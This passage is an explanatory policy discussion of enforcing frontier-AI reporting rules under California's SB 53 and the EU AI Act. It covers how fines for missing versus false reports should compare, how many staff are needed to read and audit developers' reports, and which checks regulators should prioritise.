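The fine for a missing report should also be higher than the fine for a false one. If an authority catches half of false reports but only 5% of missing ones, a company with something to hide does better by sending nothing, unless the fine for a missing report is at least ten times as high. A small company that did not know it had to report could get a warning for its first failure.

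### Whether anyone has time to read the reports

Reading reports about frontier AI should not take many people. If ten developers each send California a summary every quarter, and each summary takes two days to read, one official could read them all in 80 days a year and still have time for incident reports.

Checking the reports takes much longer. Suppose a proper audit of a developer's computing records takes three people two months. Auditing all ten developers every year would take five full-time staff who understand both AI training and accounting. People with those skills can earn far more at the companies they would be auditing. A state office with only one or two such people can read every report it receives and still have little idea whether the reports are true.

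The EU has a larger workload. The Commission was still reviewing companies' replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If each of 30 replies took one official two weeks to check, checking them all would take that person more than a year. The Commission can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Outside experts can help with difficult questions, but the AI Office still needs enough permanent staff to notice which replies raise such questions.

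In the Carnegie guide to SB 53, Singer and colleagues write that one of the important choices California has to make early is which incident reports need attention first. Deciding what to check first is also an important early choice. EPA officials preferred to spend their limited inspection time looking for facilities that had not reported at all, which Peach thought understandable. An AI office with few staff could reasonably do the same and leave most checks of routine figures to outside auditors.
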